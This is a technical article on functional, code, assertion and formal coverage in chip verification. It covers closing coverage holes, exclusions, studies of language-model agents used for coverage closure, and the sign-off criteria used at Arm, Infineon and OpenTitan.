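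Coverage models are easy to get wrong. Another group in AMIQ Consulting's article samples only when the write signal is 1, yet it has a bin for the write signal at 0. Tests can never fill that bin or the two cross bins that depend on it, so at most five of the group's eight bins can be filled. This mistake leaves visible holes. Litterick worries more about mistakes that fill bins wrongly, because teams mostly examine holes and accept hits without checking them. One common example is a bin for "reset during operation" that counts the reset at the start of every simulation, before the design has begun to operate.

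Code coverage is still needed alongside the 66 bins. Tests could fill every bin without sending a packet with an error partway through, because none of the bins cover errors. Only the code coverage report would show that the tests never exercised the transition from `RECEIVE` to `DISCARD`. The bins also leave out faulty headers, and an engineer who forgot them in both the RTL and the coverage model could reach 100% on every coverage measure.

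### Assertion coverage

The FIFO could have this assertion:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  full && write && !read |=> level == 16);
```

If the FIFO is full and a write arrives without a read, the FIFO must still hold 16 packets on the next clock tick. The part before the `|=>` is the precondition. When it is false, the assertion passes vacuously, without checking the packet count. A regression that ran for a million cycles without filling the FIFO would attempt the assertion about a million times, never trigger it and report no failures.

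An assertion attempt means only that the simulator evaluated the assertion. The assertion triggers when its precondition is true, and the simulator must then check the consequence. Assertion coverage should count triggers rather than attempts, which is why OpenTitan's guide treats each precondition as a cover point. Successful triggers, however many, cover only the situations that the tests created, and only a formal proof can cover the rest.

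The way an engineer writes an assertion can inflate its coverage count. An AMIQ Consulting article includes a check that a data signal has a known value whenever its control signal is active. The check uses `->`, SystemVerilog's ordinary logical implication operator, while the article's other checks use `|->`. The logic is the same, but with `->` the simulator treats the whole rule as a single expression with no precondition, so it can count a full pass on every cycle, even if the control signal is never active.

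An assertion can also trigger and pass while a case remains untested. For a rule such as "A must cause B or C", the assertion would pass even if A always caused B, and the team would not learn whether C worked. Litterick therefore recommends two cover points, one for A causing B and one for A causing C.

In *A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology for Verification Sign-off*, Li, Chen and colleagues describe how their team at Intel tied coverage directly to checks for a design block that it verified only by formal methods. The team sampled each functional cover when the matching assertion triggered. If the assertion failed, or if the tool had proved it to an insufficient depth, the cover's score fell to zero. This is a good answer to the complaint that coverage counts situations nobody checked, though it still depends on the assertion checking the right thing.

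### How formal tools measure coverage

A formal tool analyzes all permitted inputs at once, so counting the inputs it has tried would be pointless. Formal coverage instead measures how much of the design the proved properties check.

The broadest measure is the cone of influence. The tool starts from the signals in a property and traces backward through the circuit to everything that could affect them. Logic outside every property's cone is certainly unchecked. *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification* reports on a design that connects caches, with 362 assertions and 38,633 code items, of which 4,655, or 12%, were outside every cone. Nearly 10,000 items were in the cones of five or fewer properties, and almost all of them handled data passing through the block. The engineers had written many properties for the control logic but few for the data.

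Being inside a cone is weak evidence, however. The property that the packet FIFO never holds more than 16 packets, for example, has the header check in its cone, since refusing a packet affects the occupancy. The property would still hold if the header check were broken, because the proof needs only the logic that blocks writes to a full FIFO. The logic sufficient to prove a property is called its proof core, and it gives a much stricter measure. Li and colleagues required full cone-of-influence coverage, apart from waivers, but only reviewed proof-core coverage, explaining that 100% is difficult to reach when some proofs are incomplete.

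Many proofs on large designs are incomplete because they cover only a limited number of clock cycles. The same paper on formal metrics gives the example of an assertion that the tool had proved for 137 cycles. Its cone contained 1,200 items. The tool had shown that 55 of them were unreachable, and it could reach 865 within the 137 cycles, so coverage was 865 / (1,200 − 55), or 76%. Another 230 items took longer than 137 cycles to reach, and the tool could not determine whether the remaining 50 were reachable. The assertion could still fail in a situation involving one of those 280 items.

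Formal verification can also miss bugs because of its assumptions. Engineers write constraints to exclude illegal inputs, but a constraint that is too strict also excludes legal ones. Coverage analysis of the cache design showed that three of its 506 assumptions together forced two parts of a transaction to always arrive in the same order, so no proof applied to the other order. By proving their original assertions, Li and colleagues found only 80% of the 32 bugs they eventually fixed. They found the rest while closing coverage, which led them to overly strict constraints and missing assertions.

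Formal and simulation coverage percentages aren't comparable because they measure different things. *Calling All Engines* (Eben Aimine and Hansen, 2024) compares the two on a small design with three outputs. Simulation gave 92.94% statement coverage, since the tests ran most of the code. Formal verification gave 5.45%, because the team had proved only one property and its proof used very little of the code. The paper advises teams to close each kind separately and merge the results only for the final analysis. Merging them by counting every item that either method covered would hide how little of the code the proof used.

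### How the percentage depends on the formula

A team can report different coverage percentages from the same model and test results, depending on how it calculates them. Suppose tests hit all 10 bins in each of two coverpoints and 40 of the 100 bins in their cross. Averaging the three percentages gives (100 + 100 + 40) / 3 = 80%. Counting bins gives 60 of 120, or 50%.

Ibex's *Verification Stages* notes that the developers chose averaging because their model contains some very large crosses, which would dominate a simple count of bins. That is a fair reason, but averaging is biased toward small items. In the packet FIFO, each of the two bins in `cp_turn` contributes 10 percentage points, while each of the 52 cross bins contributes about 0.4.

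Averaging can also give the lower figure. Suppose no packet ever arrives when the packet FIFO is full, but the tests hit every bin they can otherwise. They miss one level bin, both transition bins and eight cross bins. Counting bins gives 55 of 66, or 83%. The average is 73%, because `cp_turn` scores zero and has the same weight as the whole cross.

SystemVerilog also lets engineers give each item a weight. The coverage of a group is Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where cᵢ is an item's coverage percentage and wᵢ is its weight, normally 1. Setting the weight of `cp_turn` to zero would raise the FIFO's average from 73% to 91% without any new tests.

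Copies of a block raise a similar problem. If a chip contains two FIFOs and the tests fill only one, a tool can average the two results or merge them. *Unraveling the Complexities of Functional Coverage* explains that SystemVerilog takes a weighted average unless the engineer turns on the `merge_instances` option. With merging, a bin hit in either FIFO counts as covered for both. Merging is reasonable if the copies are identical and have the same surroundings, but it can hide a fault in how one of them is connected.

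Gluska's *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias* describes a more elaborate grade that Intel used for Banias, a processor for mobile computers. The team found that the percentage of events hit was not enough, because 80% could be satisfactory or unacceptable depending on which events were hit. In the packet FIFO, for example, tests that never offer a packet to a full FIFO still hit 44 of the 52 cross bins, or 85%. The same 85% would be much less worrying if the eight missing bins were scattered across the cross.

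Intel's formula combined the share of events hit, their distribution and the importance of each monitor, which is a piece of code that counts one set of events:

G = 100 × Σ Wᵢ · (eᵢ / Eᵢ) · (min(pᵢ, Pᵢ) / Pᵢ) / Σ Wᵢ

Wᵢ is the weight of monitor i. Eᵢ is the target number of elements at the desired level of distribution, and eᵢ is the number covered. Pᵢ is the target percentage of events, and pᵢ is the actual percentage. Because of the minimum, a monitor gets no extra credit for exceeding its percentage target. The same kind of weighted average then combined the grades of small units into grades for larger ones, up to the whole chip.

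Gluska gives no worked example, so how a team would set Eᵢ is open to interpretation. For the FIFO's cross, a team could sensibly require hits at all five levels and in 80% of the bins. Tests that miss the full FIFO reach four levels and 85% of the bins, so the grade is 100 × (4/5) × (80/80) = 80. Tests that miss eight scattered bins reach all five levels and score 100. The formula separates the two cases as intended, but only because the team chose to measure distribution across levels. If it had chosen packet sizes instead, both sets of tests would score 100.

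### Fine and coarse models

An engineer can change the size of a coverage model by adding brackets to a bin declaration. Edelman shows that `bins b = {[0:99]}` creates one bin for a hundred values, while `bins b[10]` creates ten and `bins b[]` creates a hundred. Crosses multiply these bin counts, and crossing two 32-bit variables value by value would take 2^64 bins.

With a bin for each of the 17 levels and each of the 1,455 packet sizes, the packet FIFO's cross would also grow quickly, to 17 × 1,455 × 3 = 74,205 bins, of which 71,295 are possible. If every possible bin were equally likely, random tests would need about 838,000 packets on average to fill them all, compared with about 236 for the 52 bins of the coarse version. Real tests would need more, since some combinations are much rarer than others. Most of the extra bins would also add little, because a FIFO is unlikely to handle a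 700-byte packet differently from a 701-byte one.

Gluska advises, "Don't specify what you cannot cover." Gluska's team made that mistake on Banias when it asked for coverage of consecutive bus transactions in every combination of several fields, which produced a space of several million entries. The team struggled to fill it, and the holes didn't point to any clear problem. The team eventually replaced the space with several smaller ones, each aimed at a specific part of it, and the holes became manageable to analyze.

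A hard-to-reach situation can still be dangerous, and if a team leaves it out of the model, the coverage report won't show a hole. The Banias team kept smaller spaces in the same area, which is safer than dropping it entirely. Engineers can also keep a rare case as a single bin and write a directed test for it.

Litterick gives another reason to keep models lean. Many hits on irrelevant data look encouraging and can hide the holes that matter. A router, for example, uses a packet's header to decide where to send it, so Litterick would leave the packet's contents out of the router's model. AMIQ Consulting, however, recommends covering the data written to a FIFO to make sure that tests use the full width of the bus. Both positions make sense. The data doesn't affect a FIFO's decisions, but it would reveal two swapped data wires, and covering it takes only a few bins per wire.

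Engineers use what they know about the design to make a model coarser without losing much. Ibex's *Coverage Plan* puts the ADD and SUB instructions in the same category because they read and write registers in the same way, use the same arithmetic unit and respond to interrupts alike. This keeps crosses with other events small. But ADD alone can fill the bin, so this coverpoint wouldn't show whether the tests had ever run SUB. A typo in the subtraction logic, like the one that the Cadence engineer remembered, could go undetected even though the bin was full. Ibex has some protection against this, because its random programs contain both instructions and its testbench compares every result with Spike's.

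## Working through the unhit bins until coverage closes

Random tests fill the easy bins quickly, and most of the work of closure goes into the rest. *A Modest Proposal* (tomacadence, 2011), a post on Cadence's blog, describes coverage that climbs steeply early in a project and flattens toward the end. To deal with the remaining holes, engineers run a regression, merge the coverage, rank the holes, work out why each bin is empty, change something and repeat.

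### Merging the results and ranking the holes

To merge a regression, the tool adds up each bin's hits across only the tests that passed. Suppose the packet FIFO has a bug that overwrites a stored packet whenever a new one arrives at a full buffer. Every test that reaches the `full` bin then fails. If the team counted those tests, the bin would look covered even though the design had never handled a full buffer correctly. After a test's first error, the design can also enter states that a working design never would.

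Failing tests are still useful for diagnosis. In *CovVise*, Snyder and Woods-Corwin (2009) describe a coverage system they built at the computer maker SiCortex. It had about 150,000 bins and ran about 50,000 tests a day. The system stored hits from failing tests separately and flagged any bin that only failing tests had reached. Without the flag, an engineer might take such a bin for an impossible case and waive it. The system could also rank failing tests by how many bins they alone had hit, which gave a quick estimate of which failures to fix first.

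The same system distinguished lightly hit bins, which no single test had hit more than ten times, from the rest. Twenty hits in one test usually mean that the test exercised the situation properly, whereas one hit in each of twenty tests may come from the start-up sequence they share. SiCortex often saw this with control registers, where a register could collect 50,000 hits because every test wrote to it once, even though no test changed it again. In one set of results, coverage was 71.1% with the lightly hit bins and 58.0% without them.

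Grouping holes that share a cause helps engineers rank them. A single change to the tests could fill all 11 bins that stay empty when no packet arrives at a full packet FIFO, so this group is worth addressing before an isolated hole in the cross.

### Finding out why a bin is empty

An empty bin looks the same in the coverage report whatever the reason. These are the usual causes, with examples from the packet FIFO:

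| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint is too tight | The generator never makes a packet longer than 1,500 bytes, so `longest` stays empty | Widen the constraint |
| The event is too rare | The consumer reads so fast that the FIFO almost never fills | Make slow reads more likely |
| A test is missing | No test sends an error partway through a packet | Write one |
| The item is unreachable | The FIFO is full although reads have outnumbered writes | Prove it and exclude the item |
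| The coverage code is wrong | The testbench samples only accepted packets, so it never records one arriving at a full FIFO | Correct the sampling |

A design bug can also keep a bin empty, which is one reason to investigate holes rather than explain them away.

To find out why no test has hit an item, an engineer usually traces backward from it through the RTL to inputs that the testbench controls. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding*, give an example from a processor that keeps recent address translations in a small cache. The tests had never run the code that replaces entry 5. To reach it, a test has to fill the cache and then access addresses in an order that makes entry 5 the next to be replaced. Random accesses might eventually do this, but an engineer who understands the replacement rule can write the sequence directly.

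### The long tail

Whether to wait for a random hit depends on how likely it is. If each test hits a bin with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p for small p. At SiCortex's rate of 50,000 tests a day, the waits would be:

| Chance of a hit per test | Tests for a 95% chance | Time |
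|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 60 days |

Coverage flattens even when no bin is especially rare. Suppose there are 1,000 bins and each test hits exactly one of them, all equally likely. When k bins are still empty, the next test hits one of them with probability k/1,000, so the average wait is 1,000/k tests. Adding up the waits from k = 1,000 down to k = 1 gives

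1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 tests.

The first 900 bins take about 2,300 tests and the last 100 take about 5,190, including an average of 1,000 for the final bin. A manager who saw coverage reach 90% after 2,300 tests and expected to finish a few hundred tests later would greatly underestimate the remaining work.

Real tests hit many bins at once, which shortens the process, but real bins also differ greatly in probability. Suppose one of the 1,000 bins has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit per test. At SiCortex's 50,000 tests a day, the other 999 fill in about four hours, bringing coverage to 99.9%. The last bin takes another 20 days on average, and the team would have to allow 60 days to be 95% sure of hitting it. At OpenTitan's rate of 100 seeds a night for a single test, the average wait would be 27 years. If there were 100 such bins, each hit independently, filling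 them all at SiCortex's rate would take about 104 days on average.

Making a rare event more likely is much faster than waiting for it to occur. A one-in-a-million event may consist of two independent conditions that each occur in one test in 1,000. If an engineer adjusts the generator so that each occurs in one test in ten, the combination occurs in one test in 100, and 299 tests give a 95% chance of a hit. At SiCortex's rate, that takes about nine minutes. The new settings make other situations rarer, so a team would normally add a separate test with those settings and keep the old one.

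However, running more tests can't prove that an event is impossible. If three million tests have missed a bin, each test probably has less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, but that chance could still be above zero.

### Proofs of unreachability and what exclusions can hide

A formal tool can often determine whether an item is reachable. It searches for a permitted sequence of inputs that leads to the item. If the tool finds one, engineers can use it as a test. If the tool proves that none exists, they can exclude the item from the count. The tool may also run out of time without an answer, and tomacadence says the method is likely to work better on sections of a design than on a full chip.

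Reddy (2024), in *Reducing Manual Effort and Achieving Better Chip Verification Coverage*, reports how NVIDIA used this approach on chips with more than 100 million coverage targets. The report comes from Synopsys, which sells the tools, and summarizes a talk by NVIDIA's engineers. The chips contained many copies of the same blocks, each with some inputs held constant, so different parts of each copy were unreachable. On the first chip, every copy needed its own exclusions. On the next chip, the formal tool generated them automatically. Reddy calls this the project's largest single gain, adding 10% to 20% to coverage.

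Some of that gain comes from removing unreachable items from the total. If tests have hit 800 of 1,000 items and the tool proves that 100 of the others are unreachable, coverage rises from 80% to 800/900, or 89%, without any new tests. This correction is fair if the proofs are right, and it saves engineers from chasing impossible targets. But excluding a reachable item by mistake raises the percentage just as much.

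A proof can mislead if its constraints are stricter than the specification. Formal tools can't read most testbench constraints, as tomacadence points out, so engineers must write a separate set. If those constraints forbid packets longer than 1,500 bytes, the tool will correctly prove that no permitted input hits the packet FIFO's `longest` bin. But the specification allows 1,518-byte packets, so excluding the bin based on this proof would remove a legal case that nobody had tested.

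A design bug can have the same effect. Suppose the designer mistyped the capacity and the FIFO refuses packets once it holds 15. The level can then never reach 16, and the tool can prove it. The proof is correct for the RTL, but the specification requires room for 16 packets, so the empty bin is evidence of the bug. Before excluding an item, an engineer should therefore check that the specification also makes it impossible. The team should repeat the proofs when the RTL or its settings change, since an unreachable item may become reachable.

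Some newer tools propose exclusions without a proof. *UVMarvel* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to flag coverage items that look unreachable. These items become candidates for waivers, and the final coverage report can mark them as waived. This may help engineers choose which items to examine first, but a model's failure to reach an item is weak evidence that the item is unreachable, so the candidates still need a formal proof or a careful waiver review.

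### Getting the same coverage from fewer tests

Much of a random regression repeats what earlier tests have done. Chattar (2020), in *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead*, describes a machine-learning tool that Arm used to reduce this repetition. The tool read the coverage databases from past regressions and estimated the probability that each type of test would hit each bin. It then looked for the smallest total number of runs across the test types that would hit the same bins.

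These estimates are enough to forecast coverage. If test type t hits a bin with probability pₜ and the team runs it nₜ times, the chance that the bin stays empty is the product of (1 − pₜ)^nₜ over all test types. The original regression reached 77.68% average functional coverage with 5,976 tests. Using the tool's allocation, Arm reached 77.73% with 2,650 tests, 44% as many.

Coverage hardly changed. A tool that relies on past hits cannot identify which test type might reach a bin that no test has ever hit, because the estimated probability is zero for every type. It can free computers and time for work on those bins, but somebody still has to find out why they are empty.

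Synopsys sells a tool that also changes the random choices within tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Intelligent Coverage Optimization*, an article promoting the product, explains that the tool learns which choices raise coverage fastest and makes them more likely. The tool also reports constraints that may be too tight. On the third NVIDIA chip, according to Reddy, this tool and unreachability analysis gave 17% more coverage in the same number of runs, or allowed a regression 3.5 times smaller, and uncovered four unique bugs. With another Synopsys tool, the team got 33% more functional coverage and cut a different regression to a fifth of its size. These are a vendor's figures from a successful customer project. The four unique bugs are hard to interpret because Reddy doesn't give the total number of bugs each approach found.

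### Language-model agents in the loop

The 2026 survey's figures for AI use (82.8% beyond pilot projects, 9.0% broadly integrated) include older machine-learning and optimization methods, so they don't show how many teams use language models to close coverage. Verification Academy lists the main barriers to using AI as connecting it to existing tools, data availability and quality, and trust in the results, rather than cost.

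Researchers have automated much of the loop with agents, programs in which a language model writes tests, runs them through a simulator and uses the results to write more. *Spec2Cov* (Lowe, Hilaneh and colleagues, 2026) first gives the model only the specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, to keep it from copying the designer's mistakes into the tests. The simulator runs the model's first random test with 20 seeds. The agent then picks a module with coverage holes, shows the model the module's code with the missed lines marked, and asks for a new or revised test. It repeats this up to 20 times.

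Other groups restrict what the model writes. In *HAVEN*, Meng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models made too many mistakes in SystemVerilog, so their model chooses from ten kinds of step, such as writing a register or waiting for a condition, and ordinary software produces the code. Ye and colleagues trace each missed item back to the design's inputs and give the model only the relevant parts of the RTL. In *AgentDV*, Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the expected register values from the design's register map, so the model doesn't have to guess them. In *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, Vedantam (2026) asks the model to target one named bin at a time and takes the coverage figure from the simulator rather than from the model's account.

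| Work | Designs | Size of each | Coverage reached | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues | 26 | 14 to 4,492 lines | All statements in 16 designs, 49% in the largest | Not measured |
| Meng and colleagues | 19 | 180 to 11,154 lines | 90.6% code, 87.9% functional | Not measured |
| Ye and colleagues | 6 | About 800 to over 3,000 lines | 95.65% code | None reported |
| Goli and colleagues | 9 | 323 to 27,591 lines | 74.5% line, 88.4% branch | Not measured |
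| Vedantam | 3 | 18 to 46 bins | 100% functional | One, in the testbench |

These designs are small next to the Pentium 4's million lines of RTL, and the agents mostly did worse as the designs grew. The model's contribution can also be modest. Meng and colleagues reached 84.6% code coverage with fixed test patterns, and the model's sequences then added six percentage points. Much of that gain came from a few designs. On a memory interface with a complicated start-up procedure, the model raised coverage from 41.6% to 89.2%. The functional coverage figure is weaker evidence than the code coverage figure because the same system defined the bins and wrote the tests for them.

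Agents also get stuck when the missing behavior needs a long sequence. On a small encryption block, Goli and colleagues' agent covered 93% of the branches but only 37% of the lines. It could read and write individual registers, but to exercise the encryption logic it would have had to load a key, load the data, start the engine, wait and read the result. Further rounds of feedback identified the missed lines but did not help much, because the agent couldn't produce the inputs needed to reach them.

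Vedantam's one bug illustrates how closure differs from correctness. Vedantam's own testbench for a FIFO with separate read and write clocks timed some reads by the write clock, which caused extra reads and wrong data. The testbench had been in use for more than 50 days when a separate monitor that checked the data caught the mistake. The language model played no part in finding it. The monitor doesn't yet run on model-written tests, apart from one that Vedantam checked by hand, so a model-written test could fill a bin with invalid inputs and still count toward the 100%.

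Agents can also work on formal coverage. *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker Infineon in which a model writes new properties for code that the existing ones don't cover. On an error-correction design, GPT-5 raised coverage from 70.3% to 92.1%. But the share of properties that the formal tool could prove fell from 96% (22 of 23) to 80% (28 of 35). An engineer has to work out whether each unproven property is badly written, too hard for the tool, or evidence of a bug.

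A few researchers have deliberately inserted faults into designs and measured whether generated tests catch them. In *VeriBugBench* (2026), testbenches extended by a language model made 2,608 of 7,358 inserted faults visible, up from 2,256 with the original testbenches. In *CovR*, Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026) trained a model mainly by rewarding it for code coverage and added it to two existing verification systems. Coverage rose by an average of 19 percentage points, but the share of testbenches that caught every inserted fault rose by only 1.2 points. The new tests exposed further failures, but these came from errors in reference models that other language models had written, not from the designs. Those errors probably also limited how many inserted faults the testbenches could catch.

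### Whether optimizing for coverage weakens it as evidence

Random tests that fill the listed bins also produce many situations that nobody listed. Chattar values random simulation for finding "hard to think of" bugs but calls it very inefficient. This suggests an objection to tools that optimize for coverage by removing runs that add nothing to the listed bins. One of those runs might have triggered a bug in an unlisted situation. Without them, the coverage percentage would be the same but would be weaker evidence that the design works.

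Arm's figures illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose each random test has a 1 in 3,000 chance of triggering a bug that no bin describes. The original 5,976 tests would have an 86% chance of triggering it at least once. If the tool's choices didn't change the odds per test, the 2,650 optimized tests would have a 59% chance, with the same coverage. To match the original 86%, each optimized test would have to be about 2.3 times as likely to trigger the bug.

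Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. They compared their language-model system with three fuzzers, programs that repeatedly alter earlier tests and keep the useful ones. They measured condition coverage on one processor and counted how many of 90 inserted bugs each method found across three processors:

| Method | Condition coverage | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without guidance | 61.4% | 0% |
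| TheHuzz (fuzzer) | 72.2% | 36.7% |
| Cascade (fuzzer) | 79.3% | 40.0% |
| BMCFuzz (fuzzer) | 80.1% | 40.0% |
| Model guided by coverage | 88.1% | 5.6% |
| Model guided by past bugs | – | 38.9% |
| Model guided by both | 89.2% | 61.1% |

The model guided only by coverage reached more conditions than any of the fuzzers but found just five of the 90 bugs, while the two best fuzzers found 36 each. One likely reason is that the fuzzers ran many more tests and so had more chances to trigger a bug by accident. The full system needed 645 tests to reach 75% coverage on that processor, whereas the fuzzers needed between 4,352 and 17,126. The bugs were artificial, though, and the methods differed in more than the number of tests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing random runs.

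The same results also support optimizing for coverage alongside another target. Adding coverage guidance to the model that already used past bugs raised its detection rate from 38.9% to 61.1%, although coverage alone was a poor target in this experiment. Digital's engineers similarly found in the 1990s that changing their test settings to reach untried events usually exposed more bugs.

Supporters of optimization also argue that better-chosen tests are more varied. Synopsys makes this claim for its tool, and NVIDIA's four bugs are consistent with it. *BEHAVE* (2026), which does not come from a vendor, describes a design written by a language model that had passed 8,200 checked inputs before a directed search found a sequence that broke it. The design read a setting after a calculation instead of saving it at the start. Across all the designs, directed search raised average coverage only from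 93.5% to at most 94.2%, so a search can find an important bug even when coverage rises little.

A team can also spend the time it saves on more random tests. This seems the best answer to the objection, provided that the optimizer doesn't also choose the seeds for those tests. At Arm, Chattar lists soak testing (running tests for very large numbers of cycles) alongside the coverage targets, and requires it to reach its cycle target without failures. Arm also analyzes past bugs to learn which types of test are most likely to expose more. If a team fills the bins with the optimized suite and then cancels the long random runs, it saves computer time but is less likely to find bugs that nobody anticipated.

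## Setting sign-off thresholds and estimating the bugs that remain

After a team has worked through its coverage holes, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for tapeout. Companies usually set the conditions in advance as a checklist. Most items concern coverage and passing tests, which describe the work engineers have done. Engineers can use statistics on bugs and test results to estimate what that work has missed.

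### Sign-off criteria at Arm, Infineon and OpenTitan

At Arm, Chattar lists a target of 95% for line, branch and toggle coverage and "high 90s" for conditions and state machines. Each target is also marked "100% explained", so the team needs a reason for every item its tests missed. In a design with 10,000 branches, 95% coverage could leave 500 to explain.

Arm divides functional coverage into two tiers. Tests must hit everything in tier 1, while tier 2 needs coverage in the high 90s (percent) and an explanation for anything missed. Chattar doesn't define the tiers, but in the packet FIFO a team might put the `full` bin and the two transition bins in tier 1 and most of the cross in tier 2. Tests that never filled the FIFO would then fail sign-off, even if the overall percentage was high.

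At Infineon, around 100 teams at seven sites need to apply the same standard when they verify the company's products, which include microcontrollers for airbags and driver assistance. *Pre-silicon digital verification sign-off at Infineon ATV MC* (Blackmore, 2020) describes how the company separates objectives from targets. An objective is something the team must show, for example that it has exercised all the RTL. A target turns the objective into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passing test has taken a particular branch.

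The objectives are the same for every team, but the targets depend on the verification method. A team that relies on formal verification has to show that its properties hold without passing vacuously, or that they hold for a sufficient number of clock cycles. One company-wide plan sets out the objectives, and each team writes a specification that links its own targets to them. At the end, the team only has to report that every target has passed. Before that, an expert has to decide which targets are enough to meet an objective, a difficult judgment that Blackmore acknowledges depends on experience. Infineon also requires teams to check that their testbenches can detect faults inserted into the design.

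OpenTitan divides verification into stages. At V1, the testbench runs, a basic test passes, and the engineers have written their test and coverage plans. At V2, they have written all the planned tests and reached most of the coverage. V2S extends verification to the security countermeasures, which are circuits that resist deliberate attacks, and V3 is full closure. The table compares the main criteria. Its V2 and V3 entries come from an older copy of OpenTitan's *Signoff Checklist*.

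| Item | Arm | Infineon | OpenTitan V2 | OpenTitan V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line or branch coverage | 95%, rest explained | Each branch taken by a passing test | 90% | 100% |
| Functional coverage | Tier 1 full; tier 2 high 90s, rest explained | Each item hit by a passing test | 70% | 100% |
| Regression | 100% passing | All test cases pass | 90% passing | 100% passing |
| Soak testing | Cycle target met, no failures | Target number of random tests, all passing | – | At least one week |
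| Known bugs | High-severity ones closed | – | High-priority ones closed, causes of the rest known | All closed |

The 70% threshold for functional coverage is probably out of date, since Ibex's developers use 90% at the same stage. V2 is also lenient in requiring each planned test to pass with only one random seed.

Arm's 95% and OpenTitan's 100% may be the same result counted differently. If tests hit 9,500 of 10,000 branches and the team waives the other 500, coverage is 95% with the waived branches in the total and 100% without them. Keeping them in the total has the advantage that a 95% target limits waivers to 5% of the items. Chattar doesn't specify which way Arm counts.

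The choice of metrics can matter more than the percentage. OpenTitan's checklist includes line, toggle, state machine, branch and assertion coverage, but not condition coverage. Tests that never send the packet FIFO a faulty header can still reach 100% branch coverage, so they could satisfy the branch item at V3. Under Arm's condition target, the team would at least have to explain the gap.

The companies also treat known bugs differently. Arm requires its teams to close high-severity bugs, so it can release a design with minor ones still open. Even at OpenTitan, some bugs are closed without being fixed. Under the design half of the checklist, the software team reviews bugs marked "Won't Fix", since programmers will have to work around them.

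### Ibex and the chip in Chromebooks

In the configuration that OpenTitan uses, the Ibex core is at V2S, which the core's developers describe as "almost complete" but "not yet closed". They list every item on the V3 checklist, including 100% code coverage and 100% functional coverage, as "Not Started".

lowRISC's *Ibex Regression Results* (2025), from the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, gives these figures for a run on 27 June 2025:

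| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests passing | 1,511 of 1,530 (98.8%) |
| Functional coverage | 89.5% |
| Statement coverage | 97.0% |
| Branch coverage | 90.3% |
| Expression coverage | 90.9% |
| Toggle coverage | 97.3% |
| State machine coverage | 100% |
| Assertion coverage | 98.7% |

Functional coverage was just below the 90% target, and another night's seeds might have raised it just above. The pass rate was well above the 90% that V2 requires, but V3 allows no failures, and eight of the 56 kinds of test had at least one. Some failing runs timed out. In others, Ibex's results did not match its reference model's; in one run, for example, Ibex wrote 1800 to a register and the model gave 80. The fault could be in Ibex, the model or the testbench, so an engineer has to trace each mismatch before the project can reach V3.

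The least reliable test combines interrupts, debugging and other events at random, and it failed in five of ten runs. It still satisfies V2 because some seeds pass. On the checklist, Ibex's developers note that the test fails often, and they consider it a V3 test by OpenTitan's standards.

Another test accounts for 600 of the 1,530 runs. It exercises memory protection, the logic that stops programs from using memory they aren't allowed to access. The coverage model has very large crosses here, and the developers call random generation "very inefficient" at filling them. To meet their coverage goals, they also count runs that timed out, which Infineon's rule would exclude. They argue that the testbench keeps comparing Ibex with the reference model during these runs, and that the time-outs they investigated came from slow tests rather than faults. The exception is reasonable, but it depends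 on every other time-out having the same cause. They plan to use formal methods to reach the remaining coverage goals.

A chip almost certainly went on sale with Ibex at this stage. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks on the market contained OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton. These chips implement a design called Earl Grey, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, and lowRISC's *Ibex Inside* confirms that Earl Grey contains Ibex. Since the developers still list all of V3 as "Not Started", the core is very unlikely to have reached V3 before the chip went to the factory.

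OpenTitan's status pages support this. The *Hardware* page in the documentation for Earl Grey 1.0.0 lists the Ibex block at V2S and two others, for debugging and USB, at only V1. Version 1.0.0 appears to be the one in the Chromebooks, judging by the names and dates. On a later version of the page, the Ibex block is still at V2S, while a few simpler blocks, such as a timer, have reached V3.

OpenTitan's own template, *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*, is stricter. It sets V2S as the standard for freezing the RTL and V3 for the final release before tapeout, but project leads may change the milestones. Already at the RTL freeze, Google wrote in *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) that the design was good enough that a tapeout "is expected to succeed".

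In its 2026 announcement, Google reports functional and code coverage "above 90%" for the individual blocks and the whole chip, with more than 40,000 tests a night, and describes this as meeting the highest industry standards. Arm's published targets are higher, and so is OpenTitan's own V3. OpenTitan publishes the clearest definition of closure but seems to have shipped its chip without fully meeting it. The chip may still be very good, since the coverage percentage gives little information about which items remain uncovered.

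### What a waiver contains and who reviews it

A coverage report shows which items are open but not why. NASA's software handbook gives four explanations for uncovered code. The code may do something essential that no requirement mentions, the requirement may exist without a test, the code may serve no purpose, or it may exist for a configuration that the current system doesn't use. The same explanations apply to RTL, and only the last justifies a waiver. In the other three cases, the team should correct the specification, write the test or delete the code, respectively.

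A team may also waive an item that it could reach in principle but not in practice. The top bit of the packet FIFO's 32-bit packet counter is an example. A waiver for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Toggle coverage of bit 31 in the accepted-packet counter |
| Reason | The bit first changes after about 2.1 billion packets |
| Evidence | A formal proof that the counter adds one for each accepted packet |
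| Remaining risk | No test shows how software handles such large counts |
| Valid for | This counter, in the RTL version used for the proof |
| Review again if | Anyone changes the counter or its reset |
| Names and dates | The engineer who wrote the waiver and those who approved it |

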